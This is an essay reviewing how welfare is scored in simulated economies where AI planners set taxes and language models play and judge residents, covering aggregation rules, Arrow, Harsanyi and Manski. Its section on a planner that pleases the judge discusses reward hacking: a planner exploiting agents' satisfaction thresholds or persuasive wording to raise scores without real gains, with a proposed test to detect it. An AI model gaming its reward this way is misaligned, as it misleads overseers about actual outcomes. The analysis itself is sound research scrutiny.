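The two measures show different amounts of improvement. In Daxing, the share of needs met more than doubled, but the average score for the day rose by only 0.11 points, roughly equivalent to one resident in nine giving a score one point higher. Each round of simulation takes about 60 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), so Ni and colleagues ran it only once for each plan. Without repeated runs, it's impossible to tell whether the rise of 0.11 is larger than chance would produce, though the rise of 0.55 in Adlershof is more convincing.

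### When the model or the wording changes

Some researchers let the agents vote on policies instead of using ratings. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulates a referendum on public transport in which a language model represents each of Chicago's 77 community areas. The agents choose among 27 packages that combine a sales tax, a bus fare and a fee for drivers. A conventional travel model supplies the travel times and costs of each package.

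Each agent considers how a package would affect its community's income, its spending on non-essentials and its access to places such as shops and hospitals, then ranks its five favourites. The program repeatedly eliminates the package with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to the agents' next choices, until one package has a majority. Unlike adding up ratings, this method doesn't require a rating of 4 to mean the same thing for every agent.

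Yan and colleagues repeated the referendum ten times with each of two language models. In half of the tests, they also gave the agents local data, such as average incomes and how much each community relies on public transport.

| Language model | Local data in the prompt | Winning packages (sales tax, fare, driver fee) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 1%, $0.75, $0.50 in all 10 rounds |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1%, $0.75, $0.50 in 8 rounds; 1%, $0.75, $1 in 2 |
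| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.5%, $0.75, $0.50 in 6 rounds; 1%, $0.75, $0.50 in 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 0.5%, $0.75, $0.50 in 8 rounds; 0.5%, $1.25, $0.50 in 2 |

Replacing one model with the other halved the winning sales tax in six rounds out of ten. Adding local data also changed some winners. Both models usually favored low fares, and both favored charging drivers something. Yan and colleagues find the models' average preferences similar. That similarity might be enough for a city that wants a general direction, but the single best tax rate a planner found would depend on which model the designer had picked.

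Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o represent either an average Chicago resident or each of the city's 77 communities, using local data. The same two packages won in both setups, and as often in one as in the other. Representing the communities separately only spread the votes more widely.

Both language models also preferred lower taxes than those that came out best in the travel model's welfare calculation. In that calculation, the package with the highest total utility and the package that is best for the worst-off traveller both have a sales tax of 1.5%. Yan and colleagues compare the votes with this calculation and not with a real referendum, so the agents may have captured a dislike of taxes that the travel model misses, or they may have exaggerated it.

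Ji and colleagues also found differences between models in their housing simulation. They asked people to compare the models' reasoning with that of human participants. People judged GPT-4 more rational than the human in 49% of comparisons and less rational in 21%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 30% and 27%. The distribution of GPT-3.5's choices was also closer to the human one, so Ji and colleagues used that model to play the applicants.

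One applicant, John, is 50, married with one child, and can choose from four homes. GPT-3.5's response describes all four as good choices, while GPT-4's response mentions that they seem to lack a separate kitchen and raises the option of waiting for something better. John's welfare score could therefore depend on which model plays him, even though the homes and the family are the same. The comparison with humans tested how the agents reason and choose, so it leaves open whether people would rate the homes similarly.

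A more capable model isn't automatically a better stand-in for a person, because the planner needs agents who judge like ordinary people. Karten and colleagues compared models by the welfare reached in their simulation, where GPT-4o got 98% of the maximum and Llama 3.1 8B got 90%. This shows that GPT-4o is better at finding good policies and hours, but it doesn't show whether the two models would agree on who is satisfied.

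The judge's instructions also affect the scores. Ni and colleagues tell their model not to give a 4 or 5 to any resident with major unresolved problems, which helps to explain why the averages stay near 3 or below. They also tell it to reward clear improvements over the previous simulation and penalise problems that remain, so the same day could receive a different score depending on what the resident experienced before. Scores from different rounds therefore aren't strictly on the same scale.

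### One model as both person and judge

In the LLM Economist, the same model plays the workers and decides whether they are satisfied. In SRAP-Agent, GPT-3.5 both chooses homes and rates them. Ni and colleagues use a separate model as the planner, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash both writes the residents' comments and scores their days.

A model that judges the agents it plays will have trouble noticing its own errors. Suppose it overestimates how much office workers enjoy a small park beside a factory. When it plays a worker, it will write pleased comments about walking there at lunchtime, and it will then take those comments as evidence for a high score when it judges the worker's day. The score and the comments agree, but both come from the same mistaken belief.

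Ni and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of three researchers on the project, who read the simulated records of 50 residents from Daxing and followed the same scoring instructions. The researchers' scores agreed with the model's in 86% of cases, and the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order.

This is reasonable evidence that the model scores the records much as its designers would. The agreement may look stronger than it is, because an average near 2.6 suggests that most scores were 2 or 3, and two judges would then often agree by chance. The test also can't detect the error in the park example, because the researchers read comments the model had written and couldn't know whether a real office worker would have enjoyed the walk.

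Using a different model as judge would be an easy improvement. It would reveal judgements peculiar to one model, though not mistakes that several models share. Ni and colleagues suggest testing other model families and adjusting the simulated feedback to match real surveys.

### A planner that pleases the judge

A planner rewarded for workers' satisfaction can either improve their lives or learn what makes the judge call them satisfied. Reinforcement learning often produces the second result, which researchers call reward hacking. The entrepreneur's thresholds in the LLM Economist would make reward hacking easy, because a planner could set tax rates just inside the limits of as many workers as possible and avoid their penalties, even if a different schedule would leave those workers with more money or free time.

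Karten and colleagues' planner has limited means to do this. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities but not the workers' reasoning, so it would have to find the thresholds by trial and error, and a run of 3,000 steps includes only about 23 tax years. A stronger planner with more attempts would be more likely to succeed. The elections add another route, because the candidates address the workers in writing, and a well-worded platform could win votes for a tax schedule that is no better. The candidate who promised lower taxes on middle incomes was already considering how to sound fair to the typical voter.

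Ni and colleagues' system offers some evidence about what happens when a planner has a score to optimize. Their planner reads the comments but never receives the judge's 1-to-5 score. It tests each change against three formulas, one of which is the share of stated needs that the plan meets. Ni and colleagues also generate five plans in each round and keep the one with the best average on those formulas. In both districts, the share of needs met more than doubled, while the judge's score rose far less. The planner improved most on the measures it was given and doesn't appear to have learned to optimize the judge's score, though it might if it received that score.

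The LLM Economist could be tested directly by keeping the planner's final tax schedule and having other models play the workers. If most of the workers still reported satisfaction, the planner would probably have found a schedule that these personas generally accept. If reported satisfaction fell sharply while incomes and hours stayed about the same, the planner would have learned to satisfy only the model that originally played them.

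## Combining many utilities into one score

The planner needs a single number to increase, whether each agent's utility comes from an equation or a language model's judgment. The designer therefore has to choose a rule for combining the utilities, and this rule determines whose gains can make up for whose losses.

### The formulas

The simplest rule is the plain sum of the n agents' utilities:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

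A planner with this score will take 10 points of utility from the worst-off agent if that gives 11 to the best-off. A weighted sum multiplies each utility by a welfare weight ω (the Greek letter omega):

W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ωₙuₙ

With fixed weights, an agent's utility counts the same however well or badly off the agent becomes. The power mean makes the priority depend on how well off each agent is:

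W = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives average utility, which ranks policies the same way as the sum when the population is fixed. Lower values of p give more weight to worse-off agents. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean (for two agents, the square root of the product of their utilities), and as p approaches negative infinity, it becomes the utility of the worst-off agent.

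Equality times productivity contains no utilities at all. Zheng and colleagues define productivity as the total number of coins the agents hold, and equality as

equality = 1 − Gini × n/(n − 1)

The Gini index measures how far apart the agents' holdings are, relative to the total. Equality is 1 when all agents hold the same amount and 0 when one agent holds everything.

In the two-worker economy, these rules disagree about the best tax rate, although the workers behave the same way in every row.

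| Rule | 0% tax | 20% | 40% | 60% | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility (p = 1) | 62.5 | 60 | 52.5 | 40 | 0% |
| Geometric mean (p near 0) | 50 | 55 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 20% |
| Power mean with p = −2 | 34.3 | 46.8 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 40% |
| Utility of the worse-off worker | 25 | 36 | 39 | 34 | 40% |
| Equality times productivity | 100 | 104 | 96 | 76 | 20% |

In the first version of the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues list a "Rawlsian" option, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that gives all the weight to the agent with the fewest coins. That agent may not have the lowest utility. Under their utility function, an agent that has done no work and holds 5 coins from redistribution has a utility of 3.2, while one that holds 20 coins after 10 units of labour has a utility of 1.7. The Rawlsian score would give the second agent no weight. The label fits Rawls in one respect,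 since he compared people's shares of income, wealth and other all-purpose goods rather than their utility.

### What equality times productivity rewards

The product seems to balance two goals, and multiplying out the printed formulas shows that it is also a weighted sum of the agents' coins, in which each agent's weight depends on its rank by coins held. With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1⅓, ⅔ and 0. With two agents, the product is twice the poorer agent's holdings.

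An extra coin for the richest agent doesn't change the score, because the fall in equality exactly cancels the rise in productivity. A planner could take 100 coins from that agent, lose 99 of them, give the remaining one to the poorest agent, and still improve the score, provided the richest agent stayed the richest. Keeping the richest agent working raises the score only because the other agents get part of their income from the taxes it pays and the wood and stone it buys.

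Amartya Sen proposed a very similar measure in *Real National Income* (1976), average income times one minus the Gini index. Sen's version gives the richest person a small positive weight, which the factor n/(n − 1) reduces to zero.

Equality times productivity leaves out utility, so it also ignores the effort of working. If both workers in the two-worker economy had to work four more hours at the 20% tax rate, each would lose 4 points of utility, but the score would rise from 104 to 192. A planner that can only set taxes can't force anyone to work, but it can still prefer a tax schedule that leads people to work more than is good for them. The score remains popular in later work. In *EconoJax* (2024), a faster simulator in the same tradition, the government also tries to maximise equality while preserving productivity.

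### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Adding utilities requires comparisons between people that Arrow considered meaningless. The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that no observation could establish such comparisons. In 1938 he told a story about an official in India who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no scientific way to refute him. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical principle that economists bring to their work from outside.

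Zheng and colleagues adopt that principle when they give every agent the same utility function. Their comparison between agents can't be wrong inside the simulation, because they defined the utilities being compared. Averaging the satisfaction ratings that a language model reports relies on the same principle, though less obviously.

Without comparing utilities between agents, a planner can conclude very little. The Pareto principle can't rank the 0%, 20% and 40% rates in the two-worker economy against one another. Arrow asked whether another rule could build a complete ranking for society from individual rankings alone. Majority voting can't always do it. Suppose one agent ranks a low tax first, then a medium one, then a high one. Another ranks them medium, high, low, and a third ranks them high, low, medium. Two of the three prefer low to medium, two prefer medium to high, and two prefer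 high to low, so the majority's preferences form a cycle and don't give a ranking.

Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must rank one option above another when everyone does, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

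Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that measuring how strongly each person prefers an option doesn't help unless the measurements can be compared between people. The kind of comparison required depends on the rule. The sum requires only that gains and losses be comparable. Adding 50 to the 10-coin worker's utility at every tax rate leaves 0% as the best rate under the sum, because no gain or loss has changed. The rule that looks at the worse-off worker requires comparable levels of utility, and under that rule the same addition moves the best rate from 40% to 20%.

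Most power means also require utilities to have a meaningful zero. If a designer adds 200 to both workers' utilities, their gains and order stay the same, but the tax rate with the highest geometric mean moves from 20% to 0%. This would be a problem in Gather-Trade-Build, where an agent with no coins has a utility of −1.3 before it does any work. The designer would have to add a constant before using the geometric mean, and the size of that constant would influence the tax.

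### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities together. He assumed that each person chooses between gambles by expected utility, meaning that they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and prefer the gamble with the higher total. He also assumed that society's preferences have the same form, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. From these premises he proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

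Two gambles on a coin toss show why society's utility behaves like a sum of individual utilities. In the first, heads gives two people a utility of 1 each and tails gives both 0. In the second, heads gives 1 to the first person only, and tails gives 1 to the second only. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 in either gamble, so each is indifferent between them, and society must be too. This requires W(1, 1) + W(0, 0) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), where W is society's utility. Raising the second person's utility from 0 to 1 therefore adds the same amount to society's utility whether the first person's utility is 0 or 1.

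Critics have attacked the premise that society's preferences should follow expected utility theory. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case much like one in which two equally needy families want the same flat. If giving it to either family is equally good for society, the theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than having an official pick a family, but most people think the toss is fairer.

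Sen and, later, John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's proof but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best society has the largest total wellbeing. Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles, and they may not measure amounts of wellbeing. Suppose people are cautious, and each maximises the expected square root of their own wellbeing. Under Harsanyi's theorem, society then ranks policies by a weighted sum of these square roots, and the weights can be set equal here. If one policy gives two people wellbeing of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 and 5, the first has the larger total, 10 against 9. But the square roots add up to 4 for the first policy and about 4.24 for the second, so a society that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises would choose the second.

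A defender can reply that the risk people would take for a gain is the best available measure of its size. The reply has some merit, but it assumes a link between utility and wellbeing that the theorem doesn't prove. The designers of simulated agents assume this link when they count the number an agent maximises as its welfare.

The planner of Zheng and colleagues maximises the expected value of its score, so the theorem also implies that with any score other than a sum with fixed weights, the planner will go against the agents' shared preferences on some gambles. Suppose the score is the utility of the worse-off agent, and the choice is between 40 for both agents and a coin toss that gives one of them 100 and the other 0. Both agents prefer the toss, because each expects 50 from it. The planner chooses the certain 40 because the toss always leaves one agent with 0, and many people would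 agree with that choice. Inverse-income weights are harder to defend, because they can make the score fall when one agent gains and nobody loses, even when no chance is involved.

### Inverse-income weights

Zheng and colleagues use "utilitarian" to mean the plain sum of utilities in the first version of the AI Economist, but a sum weighted by inverse income in the later versions. The main text describes the weights as inverse pre-tax income, but the formula in the methods section divides by C, the coins an agent holds, and scales the weights to add up to 1.

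Zheng and colleagues don't discuss what the formula does when only a rich agent gains, but a short calculation shows it. The calculation uses two agents that have done equal labour and the paper's value of η, 0.23. It leaves out the labour term, which lowers both agents' scores by the same amount.

| Coins held | Weights | Utilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0 and 6.3 | 0.58 |
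| 1 and 100 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 and 43.7 | 0.43 |

When the richer agent gains 90 coins and the poorer agent loses nothing, the score falls by a quarter, which contradicts the Pareto principle. The richer agent's utility grows about sevenfold, but its weight shrinks about ninefold, so almost all the weight in the average goes to the poorer agent's utility of 0. With two agents and equal labour, the score starts to fall once one agent holds more than about 11 times as many coins as the other. With one rich agent and three equally poor ones, the threshold is about 8 times. Ratios like these are most likely early in a run, when one agent has sold its first house and the others have almost nothing.

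The problem arises only if the weights follow the agents' current holdings. If the weights in the example stayed at their starting values, the score would rise to 3.98. In the first version, Zheng and colleagues write the weight with a time index, so it changes as the agents get richer, but they use the weighted score only to compare taxes at the end of a run. In the later versions, they drop the index but still define the weight by holdings, and they reward the planner at every step for the change in the score. Read literally, this means the weights change during training. But the formula can't apply as written at the start, when every agent has 0 coins, because the weight would require dividing by zero.

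Karten and colleagues state explicitly that the weights in their LLM Economist change. It divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income z in the current step and recalculates the total every step. If tax and labour are ignored and η is 1, so that utility from money is the natural logarithm of income, doubling a worker's income from $50,000 to $100,000 raises their utility but reduces their contribution to the score, ln(z)/z, by 47%. With η at 0.23, the contribution would fall by about 15%. Wages are fixed within a run, so workers can double their income only by working longer hours. The score can therefore fall when workers choose to earn more, which gives the planner a reason to discourage them.

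A defender could answer that a measure of social welfare need not satisfy the Pareto principle. *The Welfare of Nations*, a paper on social preferences and the macroeconomy, imposes a weaker condition because empirical studies often find that people reject the principle. Someone might well oppose a windfall for the rich that leaves the poor no better or worse off. But a designer who holds that view should choose and state how much inequality to tolerate. In the AI Economist, the limit of 11 times instead comes from the value of η, which the researchers adjusted to help match American incomes.

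### Weighting the next coin

The Saez formula also uses weights proportional to 1/z, but it avoids this problem because its weights apply to a small change in someone's money, while the planner's weights multiply an agent's whole utility. Under the Saez formula, an extra coin for a rich person always has a small positive value.

A designer can build the same priority into a planner's score by adding the logarithms of the agents' holdings, because an extra coin raises the logarithm of a holding of C coins by about 1/C. In the example with 1 and 10 coins, this score is 2.3, and it rises to 4.6 if the richer agent has 100 coins instead. The LLM Economist gives the general version in its appendix, where Karten and colleagues apply a function G to each worker's utility before adding, and derive the weight on an extra dollar from the slope of G and the worker's marginal utility. The score in their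 main experiments doesn't have this form.

The difference also affects how to interpret the AI Economist's results. On the weighted score, Zheng and colleagues compare a planner that maximises utilities multiplied by inverse-income weights with a Saez tax that applies such weights to each additional coin. This mismatch may account for part of the planner's advantage.

In a 2016 paper, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva generalised the marginal weights by dropping the social welfare function and setting each person's weight directly, as the value society places on giving them an extra dollar. A small tax reform is an improvement if people's gains and losses in money, multiplied by these weights, add up to more than zero. As long as no weight is negative, this test never rejects a small reform that makes some people richer and nobody poorer.

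The weights can depend on facts that utility leaves out. Society might value a dollar more for someone who is poor through bad luck than for someone equally poor who prefers leisure, or more for someone who has already paid a lot of tax. In Gather-Trade-Build's "Split-World" maps, for example, water confines some agents to a half that has stone but no wood, and every house needs both. A designer who cares about equal opportunity could give those agents more weight than equally poor agents on the richer side.

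Itai Sher has shown that this flexibility can result in inconsistent comparisons between tax policies. A series of reforms, each an improvement by the generalised weights, could lead back to the starting point. A planner that learns from rewards could then collect reward for every step of the circle without ever making society better off. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by rewarding changes in a single score, which add up to zero over any complete circle if the planner doesn't discount later rewards.

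Weights can also protect an existing distribution. Many climate-economics models use Negishi weights, which scale each region's utility in inverse proportion to how much an extra dollar adds to it, so richer regions get more weight. An extra dollar then counts the same everywhere, and moving money from rich regions to poor ones doesn't raise the score. In her abstract in Equitable Growth's *Negishi Welfare Weights* (2016), Elizabeth Stanton points out that without this constraint the models would recommend equalising incomes across regions, and that most of their users don't know it is there. With logarithmic utility, Negishi weights are proportional to income, the opposite of inverse-income weights. Public preferences may lie somewhere in between. Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) found them to be more progressive than US policy but less so than the weights economists often use.

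### Adding up over time

A simulation also produces utilities at many moments, and the designer has to combine those too. Zheng and colleagues reward the planner for each change in social welfare and multiply later rewards by a discount factor of 0.998 per step. In a run of 1,000 steps, a gain halfway through counts for 37% of an equal gain at the start, and a gain at the very end for about 14%. They chose the factor because discounting helps training, but it also makes the planner favour early gains over late ones. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the total rise in welfare by the end of the run, and the path wouldn't matter.

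Karten and colleagues add up the level of welfare at every step without discounting later steps, so a month of hardship lowers their score even if the workers recover completely afterward.

### A different score, a different winner

The choice of score changes which tax system looks best in the published experiments. Across the AI Economist's worlds, the Saez tax always scored higher than the US federal schedule on inverse-income-weighted utility. Zheng and colleagues report that the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. In one ten-agent world, it did so well on this measure that the learned tax had no statistically significant advantage.

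The researchers don't explain the reversal. One likely cause is that inverse-income weights concentrate on the very poorest, while equality times productivity gives weight to everyone below the top. Suppose one tax leaves three agents with 10, 20 and 90 coins, and another leaves them with 8, 40 and 72, for the same labour. The first tax has the higher inverse-income score, 10.4 against 10.0. The second has the higher equality times productivity, 56 against 40, because the middle agent's gain outweighs the poorest agent's small loss. Effort could also contribute, since only the inverse-income score includes it.

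With ten agents, the learned tax schedules also depended on the score, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. With four agents, the schedules were similar under both scores. In the first version, Zheng and colleagues tried the taxes on human players, and the results again depended on the score. The AI's tax roughly matched the Saez tax on equality and productivity but did better on inverse-income-weighted welfare.

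Zheng and colleagues count it as a strength that their planner can maximise whichever score the designer picks. This flexibility is useful, but the designer still has to choose a score, and the agents' behaviour doesn't determine which one is right. The designer can at least find out how much the choice matters by training a planner under each of several scores. *EconoJax* trains 100 agents in about 13 minutes, where the original framework needed days, so testing half a dozen scores would take an afternoon. In the two-worker economy, this comparison would support the 20% tax, which ranks first or second under every rule in the table. The untaxed economy has the highest average utility but ranks last for the worse-off worker.

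## When the same designers write the preferences and the score

Training a planner under several scores shows how much the choice of score matters, but each of those scores still uses utilities that the designers wrote. This becomes a problem when someone offers a high score as a reason to adopt a policy. Their argument has four steps:

1. The designers write what the agents want.
2. The designers write how those wants count towards social welfare.
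3. The planner finds the policy that produces the most social welfare, calculated in that way.
4. The high score is therefore evidence that the policy is good.

A successful experiment supports the claim that the policy scores higher than the alternatives, for these agents and this scoring method. Concluding that the policy is good also requires assuming that the score measures how good a policy is. The experiment can't support that assumption, because it would have gone just as well if the assumption were false.

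If a designer mixes up a plus and a minus sign so that agents gain utility from waiting in queues, the agents will learn to queue and the planner will learn to close counters. Measured welfare will rise throughout training, and the final policy will beat every alternative on the designer's score.

A score may still be right if the designers understood what people want, but the reasons for believing they did have to come from outside the experiment. The argument also applies to reported satisfaction, because the designers choose the language model and write its instructions, although they have less control over what the agents end up wanting.

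Researchers differ in how far they take this reasoning. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real economies. Wang and colleagues come closer to doing so, concluding from the equality and productivity of 50 simulated households that their tax planner points towards "a more equitable and prosperous society".

### Same behaviour, different welfare

Even if simulated people work, trade and respond to taxes as real people do, their utilities may still be wrong. A small example shows why. Policy A gives two agents utilities of 20 and 1, and policy B gives them 9 each.

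| Utilities | Policy A | Policy B | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 20 and 1 | 9 and 9 | A, by 21 to 18 |
| Square roots | 4.5 and 1 | 3 and 3 | B, by 6 to 5.5 |
| Second agent's utility tripled | 20 and 3 | 9 and 27 | B, by 36 to 23 |

Taking square roots leaves each agent's ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the first agent still prefers A and the second still prefers B. Agents choosing between outcomes that are certain would behave exactly as before, but the sum now favours the other policy.

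Agents that maximise expected utility leave the designer less freedom, because their choices between gambles reveal more about their utilities. An agent choosing between 9 points for certain and a coin toss for 20 or nothing takes the toss under the original utilities, because it is worth 10 on average. If the utilities are replaced by their square roots, the agent takes the certain option, which is now worth 3 while the toss is worth about 2.2 on average, so an observer could tell the two versions apart.

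Multiplying an agent's utility by 3 doesn't change any of its choices, including those between gambles. In Gather-Trade-Build, a designer could triple the utility of the least skilled agent without changing the best behaviour under any given tax. (Reinforcement learning might proceed slightly differently, since the agents share a network.) But a planner that adds up utilities could then choose a different tax. We can't tell from the agents' behaviour how many units of one agent's utility equal one unit of another's, which is the problem of interpersonal comparison again.

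The planner could also be the one who applies the square roots. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) defines social welfare as a sum of h(u), where u is a person's utility and the function h expresses how much society dislikes inequality. If h(u) = u, the score is the plain sum. If h is the square root, the planner prefers B even though the utilities are still 20 and 1. The paper shows how to compute social welfare from how often people choose each option, but someone still has to choose h.

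#### People who care about equality

The economist Charles Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, proves a related result about people who care how others fare. Each person's utility depends on what they get for themselves and on how choices and opportunities are distributed across the population. Getting more for themselves always raises their utility, whatever the distribution, and the population is so large that one person's choice doesn't affect the distribution. Under a given policy, people therefore choose whatever is best for themselves. Someone who cares deeply about equality will behave exactly like someone who doesn't, but the two might choose very different policies if they were in charge.

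One of his illustrations, with numbers invented here, shows how large the difference can be. A city can offer better flats to at most half of its tenants, chosen by lot. Every tenant who gets an offer accepts and gains 1 point. If tenants care only about their own homes, the city should offer all the flats, for an average gain of 0.5 points.

Suppose that every tenant also dislikes unequal opportunity and loses 3 × φ × (1 − φ) points when a share φ of tenants get an offer. If half of them get offers, each tenant loses 0.75 points and the average falls to −0.25, so the city does best to offer no flats. If it had enough flats for 70% of tenants, it would do best to offer them all, because the average would be 0.07. The tenants accept the same offers in every case, so watching which offers they accept wouldn't tell the city which policy to choose.

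The proof applies better to a country than to Gather-Trade-Build, which has only four agents. With so few, one agent's decision to build noticeably changes how unequal they are, so an agent that cared about equality might build less. Manski acknowledges that his result conflicts with some real behaviour, such as small donations to large charities.

#### What realism can test

Zheng and colleagues give several examples of how their simulation captures features of real economies. Agents that earn little from building become gatherers and sell their materials, while skilled builders buy materials and build. Higher taxes increase equality and reduce output. High earners game the tax. These are all facts about how agents behave, and under the same taxes they would stay the same even if the social welfare score gave one agent's utility triple weight.

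Research on simulating people with language models has a similar limit. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) defines the aim as mimicking how individuals respond and behave. In one of its examples, a 26-year-old graduate student is asked whether salary, stability, personal interest or work-life balance matters most in choosing a job. A model that always gave the real student's answer would meet the aim perfectly, but a planner couldn't learn from that answer how much better off a higher salary would make the student, or how to weigh that gain against someone else's loss.

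Realistic behaviour still matters, though it isn't enough to justify trusting a welfare score. If the simulated agents overreact to taxes, the planner will mispredict hours and incomes, and even an ideal welfare function would then rank the wrong policy highest.

### What survives a change of utilities

Some conclusions don't depend on how the designer scaled the utilities. In the two-worker economy, cutting the tax from 60% to 40% is a Pareto improvement, and it remains one under any rescaling that preserves each worker's ranking. Any score that rises whenever a worker gains will put 40% above 60%. This still assumes the designer got the rankings right. If the workers also cared about something the formula omits, one of them might prefer the 60% rate.

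The ranking of the other rates depends on the weight given to each worker, but a designer can calculate how much the weights could change before the ranking changes. Suppose a point of utility for the 20-coin worker has a weight of 1.

| What a point for the 10-coin worker counts | Best of the four rates |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.45 | 0% |
| Between 1.45 and 6 | 20% |
| More than 6 | 40% |

This is more informative than a single best rate, because people who disagree about whether the poorer worker should count twice or five times as much can still agree on the 20% rate. The table covers only weighted sums of these utilities. If the designer also doubts the utility function, the workers have to choose their hours again under each alternative, since a different function can change how they respond to tax. Manski recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis, in which economists propose several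 sets of preferences and work out the best policy under each, for as long as they lack good evidence of what people prefer.

Rescaling affects some scores less than it affects a sum. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers judging a policy by the welfare of the person at a chosen rank, such as the median. This rule uses only the order of people's utilities, so taking the square root of everyone's utility can't change which policy wins, but rescaling one person's utility still can. If the rule uses the lowest rank in the example with policies A and B, B wins because the worse-off agent has 1 under A and 9 under B. If the designer multiplies the second agent's utility by 30, the worse-off agent has 20 under A and 9 under B, so A wins.

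Behaviour that nobody wrote into the simulation can be informative whichever score the designer prefers. When the tax rate on high incomes rose in Gather-Trade-Build, the least skilled agents earned less because their best customer bought less wood and stone. This finding depends on the agents' utilities and the layout of their world, so it may not hold for real suppliers, but an economist could check by looking for the same effect among the suppliers of high-earning businesses. There is no similar test for the claim that one distribution of coins is worth 8% more than another.

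### Changing the agents

A sensitivity test can also change the kind of agent. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) builds similar economies for two kinds. One uses reinforcement learning in an extended version of the AI Economist. The other uses language models in Concordia, a software library in which agents describe their intended actions and another model, the game master, decides what happens. Concordia's agents choose actions by answering what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do, rather than by maximising a utility function.

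Each economy has six agents, three expert builders and three novices. The agents can build houses, trade them or trade building skill, and their taxes pay for planting or extracting wood, stone and iron. Dizaji varies who decides how to spend the taxes. Under the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent decides how to spend its own taxes. Under the "Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian" system, the agents vote and the planner follows the result. Under the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the planner decides alone. "Full-Utilitarian" refers to this central control and doesn't mean that the planner adds up utilities.

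| Agents | Planner's goal | Measure | Leading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Results for two goals combined | Houses built relative to houses and skill traded | Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian |
| Reinforcement learning | Results for two goals combined | Productivity, equality and the position of the worst-off agent | Full-Utilitarian |
| Language models | Equality | Houses built and skill traded | Full-Utilitarian |
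| Language models | Productivity | Houses built, houses traded and skill traded | Full-Libertarian |

The leading system changes with the agents and with the planner's goal. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the agents, because Dizaji measured ratios of activities for one kind of agent and amounts of activity for the other. He also ran each setting only once, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. The reinforcement-learning agents trained for 5,000 steps, which he concedes is too few to be sure that their behaviour had settled, and a language model hallucinated in one of the simulations.

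The first two rows of the table are easier to interpret because they describe the same agents in the same runs, so which system leads depends on what the researcher measures. A further experiment varied whose votes the planner counted. Productivity was highest when all votes counted, but equality and the position of the worst-off agent were better when the planner counted a random half. These single runs can't establish that ignoring votes helps the poor, but they show how easily a researcher could support either voting rule by reporting only one measure.

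### How researchers defend the score

Designers can reply that welfare economists have always assumed the utility functions they use. Karten and colleagues defend their score this way. They measure welfare by utility because James Mirrlees did so in his 1970s theory of income tax and later theorists followed him. They use the isoelastic formula because it is standard and makes results comparable.

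They are right about the tradition. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a tradition in which values determine social welfare and a utilitarian function specifies people's welfares before adding them. Manski quotes the economists Fleurbaey and Maniquet, who wrote in 2018 that most theorists of optimal taxation probably regard utilities as "normative constructs". On that view, a utility function expresses a judgement about how to value a person's situation and need not describe anything in the person's mind.

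The tradition doesn't supply the missing premise, though. If utilities are value judgements, a high score shows only that a policy fits those judgements, which gives someone who rejects them no reason to favour it. Economists who use the Saez formula also rely on more real-world data than the designers of a simulation usually do, because they can estimate incomes and the elasticity from taxpayers' behaviour.

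Manski accepts that economists have to specify a welfare function, since policy analysis would otherwise have no clear aim, but he worries that they often study functions remote from what people actually want. He cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought in 1947 that economists could properly examine the consequences of value judgements they didn't share. Manski takes this to mean that society is responsible for the values. Society has never stated them clearly, so economists have had to guess. Manski calls his own welfare functions "pragmatic", meaning that they combine guesses about society's values, evidence about preferences, and a concern for manageable mathematics.

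By this standard, the isoelastic formula has some support because its mathematics is manageable. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why they set η to 0.23, so that choice has less support.

#### Conditional results

Another defence is that the results are conditional. The tax is best if people have these utilities and if welfare adds up in this way. That claim is legitimate and can be useful. Manski gives an example from climate economics, where researchers choose a discount rate that sets how much future costs and benefits count today. In 2007, Nicholas Stern used a low rate and called for rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a high one and favoured slow, moderate cuts. Readers could see how much depended on the rate and argue about it, including what people owe to future generations.

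Conditional results help in this way only if they are reported with their conditions. In their abstract, Karten and colleagues describe their simulation as a test bed for policy "to help build better civilizations". They mention the workers' personas but not the penalty for dissatisfaction, which affects the welfare figures. A policymaker who read only that a learned tax raised welfare by 93% would not know which assumptions they might disagree with.

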